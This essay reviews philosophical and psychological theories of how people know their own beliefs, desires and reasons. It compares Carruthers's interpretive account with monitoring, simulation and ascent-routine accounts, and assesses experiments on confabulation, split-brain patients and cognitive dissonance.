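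That reply is consistent with the theory, but it makes the theory hard to test with a beeper. An experimenter would need independent evidence of what the man was thinking, to check his report, and a way to establish that he had had no relevant imagery for several seconds beforehand. Without these, unsymbolized thinking is a difficulty for Carruthers's theory but does not refute it. Nor does it prove that people introspect, because the report that a thought occurred could also come from interpretation.

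### Knowing what one meant

Another objection concerns inner speech, on which Carruthers relies heavily. Suppose a woman says to herself "university fees should not go up". A philosopher commenting on Carruthers's essay argues that she can conclude she believes this only if she knows that she usually believes what she says to herself. To find that out, she would have had to compare her inner speech with her beliefs in the past, and for that she would already have needed a way of knowing her beliefs without inferring them from her inner speech.

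If this argument worked, it would also show that we don't know what other people believe. We learn their beliefs largely from what they say, and we have never been able to look at those beliefs separately to check that the two agree. Yet we do know what other people believe, perhaps because what they say fits with what they do, or because we are built to understand speech in a way that happens to be reliable. Carruthers can say the same about our own inner speech. The woman's belief about fees can be knowledge if the process that produced it is reliable, even if she has never checked that process.

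The commentator anticipates something like this, and suggests that by "interpretive" Carruthers may not mean a conscious inference from evidence. That seems right, since Carruthers describes the process as swift and unconscious, and compares it to understanding a sentence in our own language.

The worry also arises in everyday cases. When someone says "I must get to the bank" in her head, she doesn't have to work out whether she means the river or the place with her money. It seems that she must know what she meant before she interprets the words. Carruthers's two rules explain why she doesn't stop to consider the other meaning, but not why the first meaning to occur to her is so reliably the right one. He needs a further explanation. A plausible one is that whatever led her to produce the sentence, perhaps an unpaid bill on the table, is still on her mind when she interprets it a moment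 later. This gives her a clue to the meaning that a friend who overheard the same words would lack.

This reply works better for the topic of a thought than for the attitude. She can tell from the bill which bank she has in mind, but it gives her less help in working out whether "I must get to the bank" expresses a firm intention or is something she says every morning and never does. The ISA theory predicts that people will be much better at knowing what they are thinking about than at knowing whether they have judged it true, decided to do it or merely considered it. Hardly any of the evidence philosophers cite on this question distinguishes between these two kinds of self-knowledge.

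### Whether seeing is interpreted too

Followers of Wilfrid Sellars object that Carruthers's theory does not go far enough. They agree that we know our own beliefs through interpretation, but they see no reason to make an exception for perceptions and images. "Seeing" is as much a term of our everyday theory of mind as "believing" is. A person who says that she sees a red tomato is applying that theory to herself, and she could not do so if she had never learned it. On this view, all knowledge of our own minds is interpretive.

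Carruthers can accept that the concept of seeing comes from a theory without accepting that applying it requires interpretation. In Sellars's myth, Dick learns the concept of a thought from a theory about behaviour and later reports his thoughts without looking at his behaviour. By Carruthers's definition, a judgment is interpretive only if it relies on information about circumstances, behaviour or the rest of one's mental life. Someone who sees a tomato can judge that she sees one without any such information.

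It is less certain that she needs nothing else. Byrne points out that the mindreading faculty receives the information that there is a red tomato in front of her, which is a fact about the tomato. She might know this because she is holding a ripe tomato in the dark, and then she would be wrong to conclude that she saw it. So something about the information has to mark it as visual. Carruthers thinks the content itself does this, presumably because sight presents colour and perspective in a way that touch does not. Byrne finds his remarks on this insightful but thinks he makes the problem look easier than it is.

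A related argument suggests that we may introspect our beliefs after all. The psychologists Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek observed that we often use our own beliefs to work out what others believe. If we know that Louise is an expert on British history, we conclude that she knows the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and we must draw on our own belief about the date to do so. But if the mindreading faculty has access to that belief when it attributes it to Louise, it seems that it should be able to attribute the same belief to us just as directly.

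Byrne thinks this argument confuses two kinds of access. The faculty needs access to *what* we believe, in this case that the battle took place in 1066, but it does not follow that it has access to the fact *that* we believe it. This answer defends Carruthers against Friedman and Petrashek, but it creates another problem for him. The faculty also receives *what* we see, and by the same reasoning this does not give it access to the fact *that* we see it. Carruthers must therefore explain why the step from "there is a red tomato" to "I see a red tomato" is easy, while the step from "the battle was in 1066" to "I believe the battle was in 1066" requires interpretation. His best answer is that sights, unlike beliefs, are marked as what they are.

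In 2009 Carruthers held that our access to our own attitudes always results from self-interpretation. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he held that our access to our thoughts is almost always interpretive. According to Byrne, the book allows non-interpretive access to some states that involve emotion, such as a current feeling of wanting or liking something. This exception fits his theory if such feelings are broadcast along with sights and sounds, but wanting is a standard example of a propositional attitude. On the later view, a woman who feels a sudden desire for ice cream can know about it by introspection, although she still has to interpret herself to find out whether she has decided to buy some.

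## Accounts that give self-knowledge its own route

Carruthers's main rivals all think we can learn about our own beliefs in some way that we cannot learn about anyone else's. They disagree about how it works and whether we need it to understand other people.

### Copying a belief

Nichols and Stich start from the common assumption that beliefs and desires are representations that do different jobs in the mind. If a woman believes that the shop is open, her mind stores a representation with that content in a way that lets her reason from it and act on it. Nichols and Stich say that this representation is in her Belief Box. If she wants the shop to be open, she has a representation with the same content in her Desire Box. The boxes are only a way of grouping states that have similar causes and effects, so the states in one box need not be close together in the brain.

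On this theory, she learns of her belief through a monitoring mechanism, which works in three steps:

1. It copies the representation "the shop is open" from the Belief Box.
2. It inserts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___".
3. It puts the result, "I believe that the shop is open", back into the Belief Box.

For a desire, the mechanism copies a representation from the Desire Box and puts it in the frame "I desire that ___". The result still goes into the Belief Box, because it is a belief about what she wants.

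Nichols and Stich think such a mechanism would be trivial to build, since a simple program could do the same to sentences in a computer's memory. It would also explain why people can report very specific thoughts while sitting still. Because the mechanism copies a thought's whole content, people could report a belief about eight city blocks as easily as one about nine.

The mechanism only detects mental states. A child needs her theory of mind to draw conclusions from "I want the ball". Nichols and Stich suppose that the mechanism is innate and starts working long before the theory of mind is complete. A very young child might therefore know that she wants the ball but be unable to work out that she would want to look under the bed if she thought the ball was there.

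Nichols and Stich are much less sure how we know our own perceptions. A woman looking into a quarry can believe that there are rocks down there and also that she sees rocks. If there is more to seeing than representing the rocks, copying a representation will not capture all of it. They tentatively propose separate mechanisms for perception but say they have no idea how these would work. Carruthers, by contrast, thinks we can introspect what we see and finds it much harder to explain how we know what we believe.

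Nichols and Stich cite research by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as evidence that people can report their thoughts accurately. In a typical experiment, people think aloud while multiplying 36 by 24, and the researchers compare what they say with the steps the calculation requires. In another study, people saw two letters, such as R and P, and had to say whether the letters were in alphabetical order. They reported running through a stretch of the alphabet, such as L to T, and they took longer to answer when they reported more letters.

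These experiments are weak evidence for a monitoring mechanism, because someone who runs through the alphabet in her head is using inner speech, which Carruthers agrees we can introspect.

### Telling a belief from a desire

The woman's belief that the shop is open has the same content as her desire that it be open. If the mechanism copies only the content, it has no basis for adding "I believe that" rather than "I desire that". Roche points out in *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection* that the boxes do not solve this problem. They are metaphors for what the states do, so the mechanism cannot detect which box a representation came from.

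The philosopher Alvin Goldman has given two answers to this question. In 1993 he suggested that we recognise our mental states by how they feel. This is plausible for headaches and itches, and he thought it might also work for attitudes such as doubt, surprise and disappointment.

Nichols and Stich reply that if the feeling reveals only what type of state she is in, the woman may learn that she has a belief but not that it is about the shop. If it also reveals the content, they argue, there must be a different feeling for everything she can believe. They say that believing 17 is prime feels no different to them from believing 19 is, and that neither belief feels like much. They also object that nobody knows how a mechanism could detect such feelings and turn them into beliefs about one's own mind.

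The first half of this objection is compatible with a combined theory, in which a feeling identifies the type of attitude and copying supplies the content. But such a theory would work only if beliefs felt different from other attitudes, and many beliefs seem to have no feeling at all.

By 2006 Goldman had a theory much like Nichols and Stich's, but he added that the mechanism recognises the type of a state by its neural properties. This is a better answer because beliefs and desires affect what we do in different ways, so there must be some physical difference between them, and a mechanism could respond to that difference without the person feeling anything. To test this, researchers would have to find out what the difference is.

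A mechanism that handles several types of attitude may need a separate channel for each, or there may be several mechanisms. Mark Engelbert and Carruthers argued in 2010 that brain damage should then sometimes destroy one and spare the rest, leaving some people able to report their beliefs but not their desires, or what they see but not what they hear. They took the apparent absence of such people as evidence against the theory.

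Roche replies that someone who lost one channel would still have another way of learning her own attitudes. People sometimes confabulate, reporting an intention or judgment they never had because it would make sense of what they did. This shows that we can attribute attitudes to ourselves by interpreting our behaviour and circumstances. Nichols and Stich accept that we sometimes do, as does Goldman. A woman who could no longer detect her desires could work out most of them this way. She might make more mistakes than before, but other people would seldom notice, because we usually trust what people say about their own minds.

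Roche's reply answers Engelbert and Carruthers, but it also makes the theory harder to confirm. Nichols and Stich hope to support it by finding people who cannot detect their own mental states but still understand other people's. If Roche is right, such people may seem almost normal in conversation, so psychologists would need more sensitive tests to find them.

### Children's errors and the charge of being ad hoc

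Nichols and Stich explain three-year-olds' mistakes about the Smarties tube by saying that an immature theory of mind overrides a weak memory of the earlier belief. They add that their account does not specify which representation determines the answer when the two conflict, and that only experiments can settle this. So if three-year-olds had answered correctly, Nichols and Stich could have said that the memory overrode the theory of mind.

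That flexibility is not in itself a fault, since a theory of how we detect our current beliefs need not predict how well we remember them later. But if the theory is compatible with both right and wrong answers to the self question, neither answer gives it much support.

The same problem weakens Nichols and Stich's summary of the research on children. They review seven kinds of task and conclude that their theory is compatible with all the results, while the results from four kinds are awkward for theory-theory. Their theory fits partly because it doesn't predict when children will come to understand other people. Nichols and Stich accept that if children did equally well on their own and other people's mental states across many tasks, the theory would need a separate and independently plausible explanation for each case.

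Nichols and Stich's explanation of the Smarties error makes one prediction of its own, that a reminder should help children answer the question about themselves but not the one about someone else. The evidence on reminders is mixed, so they have only partly answered the charge that their explanation is ad hoc.

### One faculty with an inner channel

The monitoring mechanism works separately from the theory of mind we use on other people. On a second kind of theory, we use a single faculty to understand both ourselves and others, but it has two sources of information. To work out what a woman's brother believes, her faculty relies on what she sees, hears and remembers about him, but it receives her own beliefs through an inner channel. It applies the same concept of belief in both cases.

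The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé may have held the two-input account. In 1999 they suggested that autistic people might know as little about their own minds as about other people's, because they "lack the cognitive machinery" to represent their thoughts as thoughts. Nichols and Stich quote this passage as an example of theory-theory about the self. But Frith and Happé were describing the machinery that classifies thoughts, and they didn't say whether it gets information about a person's own thoughts by inference or through an inner channel.

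On this account, a person with direct access to her own beliefs still needs a theory of mind, because it supplies the concept of belief. A thermometer can respond to the heat of an oven, but a cook learns nothing from the reading unless she knows what temperature is. Similarly, the inner channel might deliver "the shop is open" with a mark that distinguishes it from a desire, and the person would use her theory of mind to recognise the mark as the sign of a belief.

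This brings the two-input account very close to the monitoring mechanism. Nichols and Stich consider the suggestion that their mechanism is just a part of the theory of mind, and reply that if damage could destroy that part and spare the rest, or the reverse, the suggestion is their own theory in different words. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in their predictions about someone whose general understanding of minds has broken down. Nichols and Stich expect her to still detect her own beliefs, whereas the two-input account predicts that she will lose this ability too.

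The account can explain the Smarties error more simply than Nichols and Stich do. If a three-year-old has no adequate concept of belief, she cannot classify what comes through the channel as a belief, so she never stores the memory "I believed there were Smarties in the tube". The account doesn't have to assume that she has the memory but that it is too weak. But it has trouble explaining the children who did mention a false belief when they had help. Like Nichols and Stich's account, it also leaves the type of attitude unexplained, because something must mark the belief as a belief before the faculty can recognise it.

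### Knowing oneself first

Goldman is best known for defending simulation theory, and in his version we need to know our own minds in order to understand other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates simulation with a chess player who wants to know what her opponent will do. With Goldman's use of introspection added, she proceeds as follows:

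1. She imagines having her opponent's position, beliefs and goals.
2. She lets her own decision-making work on these imagined states, without acting on the result.
3. She introspects the result and finds that it is a decision to take the bishop.
4. She attributes that decision to her opponent.

Simulation theorists have had trouble saying exactly what makes one mental state a simulation of another. A plausible definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia requires the simulating state to resemble the other state and to come from reusing the kind of mechanism that normally produces it. If I picture the banana that Lisa is looking at, my image resembles her experience, and it counts as a simulation if I form it with the mechanism I would use to see a banana. Resemblance alone is not enough, because her experience also resembles my image but does not simulate it.

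The chess player needs self-knowledge for the third step of her procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Goldman held in 1989 that before people can attribute mental states to others by simulation, they must have the concepts of those states and be able to attribute them to themselves by introspection. The psychologist Paul Harris seems to have held a similar view, though he was less clear about it. Perner (1994), in *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation*, agrees that some introspective access is necessary. A player who merely imagines being her opponent hasn't yet judged anything about the opponent. To say what the opponent will decide, she has to stop imagining and report what she found.

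Simulation is harder to use to explain what someone has already done. Suppose a neighbour walks to the gate and turns back. You might guess that he wants his umbrella and believes it is in the house, imagine having both that desire and that belief, and check whether you would turn back too. But countless other beliefs and desires would also have made him turn back. Roche argues that you must have some other way of narrowing these down to a few sensible guesses, and that this would let you understand people fairly well even if you could not introspect the result of a simulation.

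#### The argument from children's errors

If we understand others by first introspecting our own minds, as Goldman argues, children should be able to report their own mental states before they can report other people's. Gopnik and other theory-theorists took three-year-olds' errors about the Smarties tube as evidence against him, since children who misreport their own beliefs seem poorly equipped to use introspection to work out anyone else's.

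A simulation theorist can reply that introspection reveals only present beliefs, and the child no longer holds her earlier belief about the tube. If she has forgotten it, she may have to simulate her earlier self much as she would simulate someone else, by imagining that she hasn't seen the pencils and asking herself what was in the tube. A child who cannot ignore what she now knows will answer "pencils" both when asked what she thought and when asked what the newcomer will think.

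This reply explains why children find the two questions about equally hard. It also fits Sobel's finding that young three-year-olds do slightly better on the self question, if a few of them still remember what they thought. But the reply depends on the self question not testing introspection, so children's correct answers cannot show that they introspect either.

#### What John would say he knows

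Perner and Deborrah Howes devised a different test of whether children simulate. In their story, John tells Mary that he will put some chocolates in one of two places. While she is away, he puts them on the top shelf, and after he leaves, someone moves them to the bottom shelf. John still thinks they are on the top shelf, and he also thinks he knows where they are.

Children of five and six could say where John thought the chocolates were. But when the experimenters asked how John would respond if someone asked him whether he knew where they were, many of the children said he would answer no. Perner argues that a child who simulated John should find both questions about equally easy. She would imagine having put the chocolates on the shelf and then being asked whether she knew where they were, and she would say yes.

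Harris objected that the questions had different forms and that children might have misunderstood them. Perner and a colleague therefore repeated the experiment with 30 children aged four years eight months to five years five months. They gave the children a choice of answers to each question, with cards that illustrated the choices.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| If we ask John where the chocolates are, what will he say? | 70% |
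| If we ask John whether he knows where they are, what will he say? | 33% |
| If we ask Mary whether John knows where they are, what will she say? | 37% |

Thirteen children were right about where John would say the chocolates were but wrong about whether he would say he knew, while only two did the reverse. The question about Mary was no harder than the second question about John. This is also surprising if children simulate, because they would have to imagine being Mary imagining being John.

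The philosopher Robert Gordon suggested that the children might have thought John would be unsure whether he knew. Perner replies that older children should then make the mistake more often, since younger ones pay less attention to uncertainty and tend to count even their own guesses as knowledge. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that a child who knows John is wrong hears "does he know?" and answers that question herself, without simulating anybody. The experiment is good evidence that these children didn't answer the second question by simulation, but they may still have used simulation for other questions.

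Perner thinks simulation works best for finding out the content of someone's thoughts. If we know that Sven thinks all Italians like pasta and has just heard that Maria is Italian, we can infer for ourselves that she likes pasta and attribute that conclusion to him. We would reach the same conclusion if Sven merely hoped these things, so we need something other than simulation to find out whether he believes or hopes them. Someone who imagines putting chocolates on a shelf could be simulating a person who knows they are there, wrongly believes it, or is pretending, and she has to decide which before she starts.

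Perner thinks emotions are an exception. When he imagines a seedy-looking character following him down a dark alley, he gets a creepy feeling and his heart beats faster, so he can recognise the emotion from the simulation. He cannot recognise a belief this way, because imagining that something is so does not make him believe it. Goldman could reply that we first learn what belief is by introspecting our real beliefs, and then apply the concept when we set up a simulation. That would preserve his claim that self-knowledge comes first, but it would give simulation a smaller role.

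### Looking at the world instead

The remaining approach avoids the question of how we look inward. If someone asks you whether you believe there will be a third world war, you will probably think about armies and treaties, not about yourself. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that you would consider the same things if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency". Gordon has developed the idea most fully as an account of how we attribute attitudes. He uses the term "ascent routine" for the move from a question about belief to a question about the world.

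A woman who wants to know whether she believes the shop is open would instead ask whether it is open. She would think about the day and time, conclude that it is open, and put "I believe that" in front of her answer. Alex Byrne states the procedure as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p.

This would ordinarily be a bad inference, because many shops are open that she has no beliefs about. But she can follow the rule only if she believes the shop is open, so her conclusion that she believes this will be true even if the shop is shut. She can't use the rule to learn what her brother believes, because he may well have no idea whether the shop is open. The procedure is reliable and differs in kind from the way she learns about other people, so it counts as introspection in the sense used here, even though she never looks inward.

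It also avoids the difficulty about types of attitude. The woman doesn't have to recognise her state as a belief, because she answers the question "is the shop open?" with what she takes to be true. Her desire that the shop be open doesn't affect her answer, unless she is prone to wishful thinking.

But the procedure works less smoothly when she has no opinion. If she can't tell whether the shop is open, she should say that she has no belief either way. To do this she must notice that she has failed to find an answer, which is a fact about her, not the shop. And if she makes up her mind only when someone asks, the procedure will give the right answer about what she believes now, but she could be wrong to assume that she believed it all along.

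Nichols and Stich agree that children and adults often treat "do you think that p?" as a question about p, and that "I believe that p" is often just a guarded way of saying p. They warn psychologists to allow for this when interpreting experiments. But they consider the ascent routine clearly inadequate as a general theory, because it doesn't explain many other things we know about our own minds.

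#### Hopes, wants and intentions

Goldman asks how someone could use an ascent routine to find out whether she hopes her team won yesterday. Asking herself whether the team won would tell her only what she believes. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* illustrates the objection with a character called Gertrude, who has to draw different conclusions about someone depending on whether that person hopes, despairs or predicts that the Yankees will win. The content is the same in each case, so reusing it won't tell her which conclusion to draw. She must also consider something else, such as the attitude itself or its strength, and Goldman argues that Gordon doesn't explain how she becomes aware of that.

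Gordon has since described ascent routines more broadly. On this description, a speaker reports an attitude by reusing the process that would have produced a simpler utterance expressing it. Someone ready to say "it's raining" can say "I believe it's raining" instead. Similarly, someone ready to exclaim "let them have won!" could say "I hope they won". The broader description does not require her to notice a feeling or inspect her own state, but some mechanism in her mind must still respond to the difference between hoping and believing for her to say "I hope" and not "I believe". Nichols and Stich's theory needs a similar mechanism.

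Byrne looks for a question about the world to match each attitude. To find out whether she wants to go to a party, a woman might ask whether going would be desirable. This often works, but people can think something is desirable without wanting it. A smoker may judge that quitting would be best and still want only a cigarette. Byrne could say that the smoker sees something desirable in the cigarette, such as the pleasure of smoking it, but she would still need to know which of the two considerations moves her.

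For intentions, the natural question is "what will I do?" If a man concludes that he will take the early train, he can usually say that he intends to take it. But he may also conclude that he will miss the train, because he always does, and he would be wrong to infer that he intends to miss it. To avoid this mistake, he has to know whether his prediction comes from a decision or from evidence about his habits. That is a fact about his own mind, which the procedure was supposed to let him avoid examining.

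Open-ended questions are another difficulty. When someone asks "what are you thinking about?" or "how did you work that out?", there is no statement p whose truth you could check, so Nichols and Stich conclude that the procedure cannot cover these cases. Their own mechanism can more easily explain how we know what we are thinking about, though it would also need a way to select one thought from the thousands of beliefs a person has stored.

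#### Past beliefs

The obvious way to apply the procedure to a past belief is to replace "what did I think was in the tube?" with "what was in the tube?" Wimmer and Hartl thought three-year-olds understand the self question this way, so the children's mistake may come from using a method that works well for present beliefs. Saltmarsh's results with a misleading box that held two different things in turn count against this explanation.

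Adults must use some other method for past beliefs, or at least a better version of this one. Gordon's account of how we understand other people suggests one. He holds that to attribute a belief to Smith, you imagine being Smith and say what is so from Smith's point of view. If you then say "Dewey won the election", you can attribute that belief to Smith. You could do the same with your earlier self, by imagining that nobody has opened the tube and asking what is in it. This would give the right answer, "Smarties", without introspection. You would then learn about your past beliefs in much the same way as you learn about other people's, even if you had a special way of knowing your present ones.

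### What should break down together

Carruthers compares four accounts of how understanding ourselves relates to understanding others. All but his own allow us to introspect our attitudes. The accounts make different predictions about which abilities a person could lose separately, for example through brain damage or a developmental condition.

Roche's argument about interpretation makes these predictions less sharp than they may seem. Someone who lost the ability to introspect might still report her attitudes, but less well, and on Goldman's theory she might still understand other people fairly well without simulating them. If the abilities to understand oneself and to understand others can break down separately, that would count against Carruthers's single faculty. It would not prove that people introspect, because there could be two separate faculties, one for oneself and one for others,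 that both work by interpretation.

Ascent routines are not in the table because they require no special mechanism for detecting beliefs. If Gordon is right, anyone who understands the word "believe" and can answer questions about the world should be able to report her present beliefs, even if she understands other people poorly.

| Arrangement | Defender | Could someone lose access to her own attitudes but still understand others? | Could someone stop understanding others but still detect her own attitudes? |
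|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent mechanisms | Nichols and Stich | Yes, if only the monitoring mechanism fails | Yes, if only the theory of mind fails |
| One faculty with two inputs | Frith and Happé, on one reading | Yes, if the inner channel fails, though she could still interpret herself | Not if the faculty itself fails, because she needs it for both |
| Self-knowledge first | Goldman | No, as far as understanding others depends on simulation | Yes, if she can introspect but cannot simulate other people |
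| Mindreading first | Carruthers | No, though losing inner speech or imagery could make her worse at reporting her attitudes | No, because the same faculty interprets everyone |

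## When adults misreport their own attitudes and reasons

Rival theories of self-knowledge also predict different mistakes in healthy adults. Suppose an experimenter gets a woman to nod while she listens to a speech, on the pretext of testing her headphones, and then asks whether she agrees with it. If she knows her own opinion directly, the nodding should not affect her answer. If she has to interpret herself, she may take the nodding as a sign that she agrees, and sincerely report an opinion she doesn't hold. Carruthers rests his case for the ISA theory mainly on mistakes of this kind.

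The argument works only if the woman's report is sincere, false and about what she thinks now. If she is wrong about what she thought last week, the error may be in her memory. If she is wrong about why she agrees, she has reasoned badly about causes, which a mechanism that only detects attitudes would not prevent. If the nodding has changed her mind, her report is true.

### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

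In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

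In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The experimenters hoped that this pair would make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

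These are errors about causes. A shopper who says the right-hand pair of stockings is the best probably does think so, and is wrong only about what made her think so. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing that their position affected the comparison.

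The more important finding concerns observers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how far each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the application said how such details would influence them.

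| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, and observers were just as accurate about it (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. Everyone knows that good grades make someone seem intelligent, so participants could give the right answer without observing anything in themselves.

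The evidence is weaker than these correlations suggest. Each is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one pair per detail, so the low ones are very imprecise. Averaging also hides individual differences. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others like her less, and all of them knew how it had affected them, the averages would not show that knowledge. When critics reanalysed the data, they found evidence that the participants had some access to what had influenced them.

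Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have special knowledge of their own attitudes. They say that a person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she has, and knows more than an observer about her emotions, evaluations and plans. They are sceptical about people's knowledge of how these states arise. So their results refute the strong view that the mind is transparent to itself, but do not support Carruthers's claim about attitudes.

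### When people know what drove their choices

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation. People passed such a test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made a hundred choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much it actually had.

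The reported and estimated weights matched well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding everyone who did so only lowered the correlations to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Given a description of the studies of homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

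Morris and colleagues then showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them according to how well they worked out the weights. Even so, these observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices.

The advantage might come from something other than introspection, such as a participant knowing from past experience that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the participant in age, race and similar traits. But they don't claim to have proved that people introspect. The ISA theory can also explain the result. A participant who said "too much traffic" to herself on many trials could remember having said it, while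 the observer saw only which home she picked.

The results probably differ from those of the stocking study because the influences were of a different kind. The attributes were laid out in a table, the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and people expect size to matter in a home, whereas they don't expect the position of a pair of stockings to matter. People may be good at reporting reasons they considered but bad at reporting influences they never thought of as reasons.

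Research on food, by contrast, suggests that people often don't know what influences their choices most. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and also rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had influenced their choices most, and guessing would produce about 11%. However, 27 choices are not many for estimating how much weight a person gives each of nine attributes. In simulations, Morris and colleagues found that they needed about a hundred choices to measure each person's weights accurately, so some of the apparent ignorance in the food study may be measurement error.

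### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side of centre, and in most people the left half controls speech. After the operation, an experimenter can therefore show the right half something that the speaking half does not see.

In the 1970s the psychologists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half of the brain controls, chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said, without any sign of guessing, that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

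This was another error about the cause of an action. Carruthers makes more use of a different case, in which the experimenter flashed the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient got up to leave, and when the experimenter asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. He was reporting what he intended at that moment. If he had no such intention, he made the kind of mistake Carruthers needs for his argument.

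The patient may really have intended to get a Coke, though. He could have decided he wanted one after finding himself on his feet, in which case he was wrong only about what had made him stand up. Even if he did misreport his intention, defenders of direct access have an easy explanation. The surgeon had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain, so a monitoring mechanism in the speaking half could not copy an intention held in the other. He would have to interpret his own behavior even if everyone else has direct access to their intentions.

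The evidence also comes from very few people, and researchers still disagree about how completely the operation divides the mind. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two such patients could say whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view, but could not compare shapes on opposite sides of it. Still, the cases show that people can explain themselves fluently and without apparent doubt even when they lack the relevant information.

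### Nodding and shaking the head

The example of the woman with headphones comes from experiments. In 2003 the psychologists Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty had students nod or shake their heads while listening to arguments that students should have to carry identity cards. When the arguments were strong, the students who nodded agreed with them more than those who shook their heads did, but when the arguments were weak, they agreed less.

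The second result rules out the simplest form of self-interpretation. If students had reasoned "I am nodding, so I must agree", nodding should have increased agreement with weak arguments too. Briñol and Petty suggested that nodding makes people more confident in whatever they are thinking, so someone who thinks a weak argument is silly becomes surer of that when she nods.

The students were reporting current attitudes, so this experiment is more relevant than the one with stockings. Carruthers can say that the mindreading faculty interprets a student's nod as agreement with her own inner comment, and so credits her with a firmer judgment than she has made. But her judgment may really have become firmer. We often change our minds because we gain or lose confidence in our own thoughts, and a student who had done so would be reporting her opinion correctly. The experimenters measured her attitude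 by asking her about it, so we can't tell from their results whether her attitude changed or she misreported it.

Petty and Gary Wells reported in 1980 that nodding increased agreement with a broadcast message. Petty, Briñol and their collaborators did much of the later work on such effects, so it has had less independent testing than the experiments on dissonance.

### Writing against one's own opinion

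Later psychologists tested dissonance and self-perception by having students write essays against their own views. They told some students to write and reminded others that they could refuse. Studies usually found that students who felt free to refuse moved further towards the position they had defended. Festinger's followers said these students changed their views to relieve discomfort. Bem said that an essay someone writes freely is better evidence of her opinion than one she writes under orders, both for onlookers and for the writer herself.

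*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was based on a 1983 study that had found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. In most laboratories, two groups of students had to write essays arguing for higher tuition fees, and a third group wrote about other university policies. The analysis of attitudes after the essay included 3,822 students. The "before" figures come from those who had also answered the question in an earlier session. Higher numbers mean a more favourable attitude or a stronger feeling of conflict.

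| What students wrote | Attitude before | Attitude after | Feeling of conflict (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against their own view, free to refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Against their own view, under instruction | 1.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| About other policies, free to refuse | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no effect on their attitudes. Writing the essay changed their attitudes slightly. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to comments on the replication, maintains that the replication raises serious doubts about this kind of experiment and that much of the earlier research used samples that were too small.

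The result is as much a problem for Bem as for many dissonance theorists, because an onlooker would learn more about a writer's opinion from an essay she could have refused to write. The small effect of writing the essay has several possible explanations. Vaidis and colleagues point out that students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments for higher fees. In that case their attitudes changed and they reported them correctly. Vaidis and colleagues also argue that the students' discomfort counts against self-perception theory, which doesn't predict it. But a student could feel uncomfortable and still infer her opinion from her essay. The discomfort also didn't seem to cause the change, since the students who felt it most ended up less favourable to the policy.

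Carruthers draws a more specific argument from experiments in which students wrote essays against their own views. In some of them, students first had a chance to say that the issue was unimportant, or that they weren't responsible for the essay, and then reported little change of attitude. He infers that the essay had not changed anyone's mind. On his account, students who had to state their attitude straight away gave the answer that made them feel better and took it for their real opinion.

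That would be a sincere error about a current attitude. But the argument depends on the effect of free choice that the 39 laboratories failed to find. Vaidis and colleagues also note that a 1995 study, which offered students the first of these ways out, had about 20 people per group and effects that may be too large to be realistic. These experiments give Carruthers little support until someone repeats them with larger samples.

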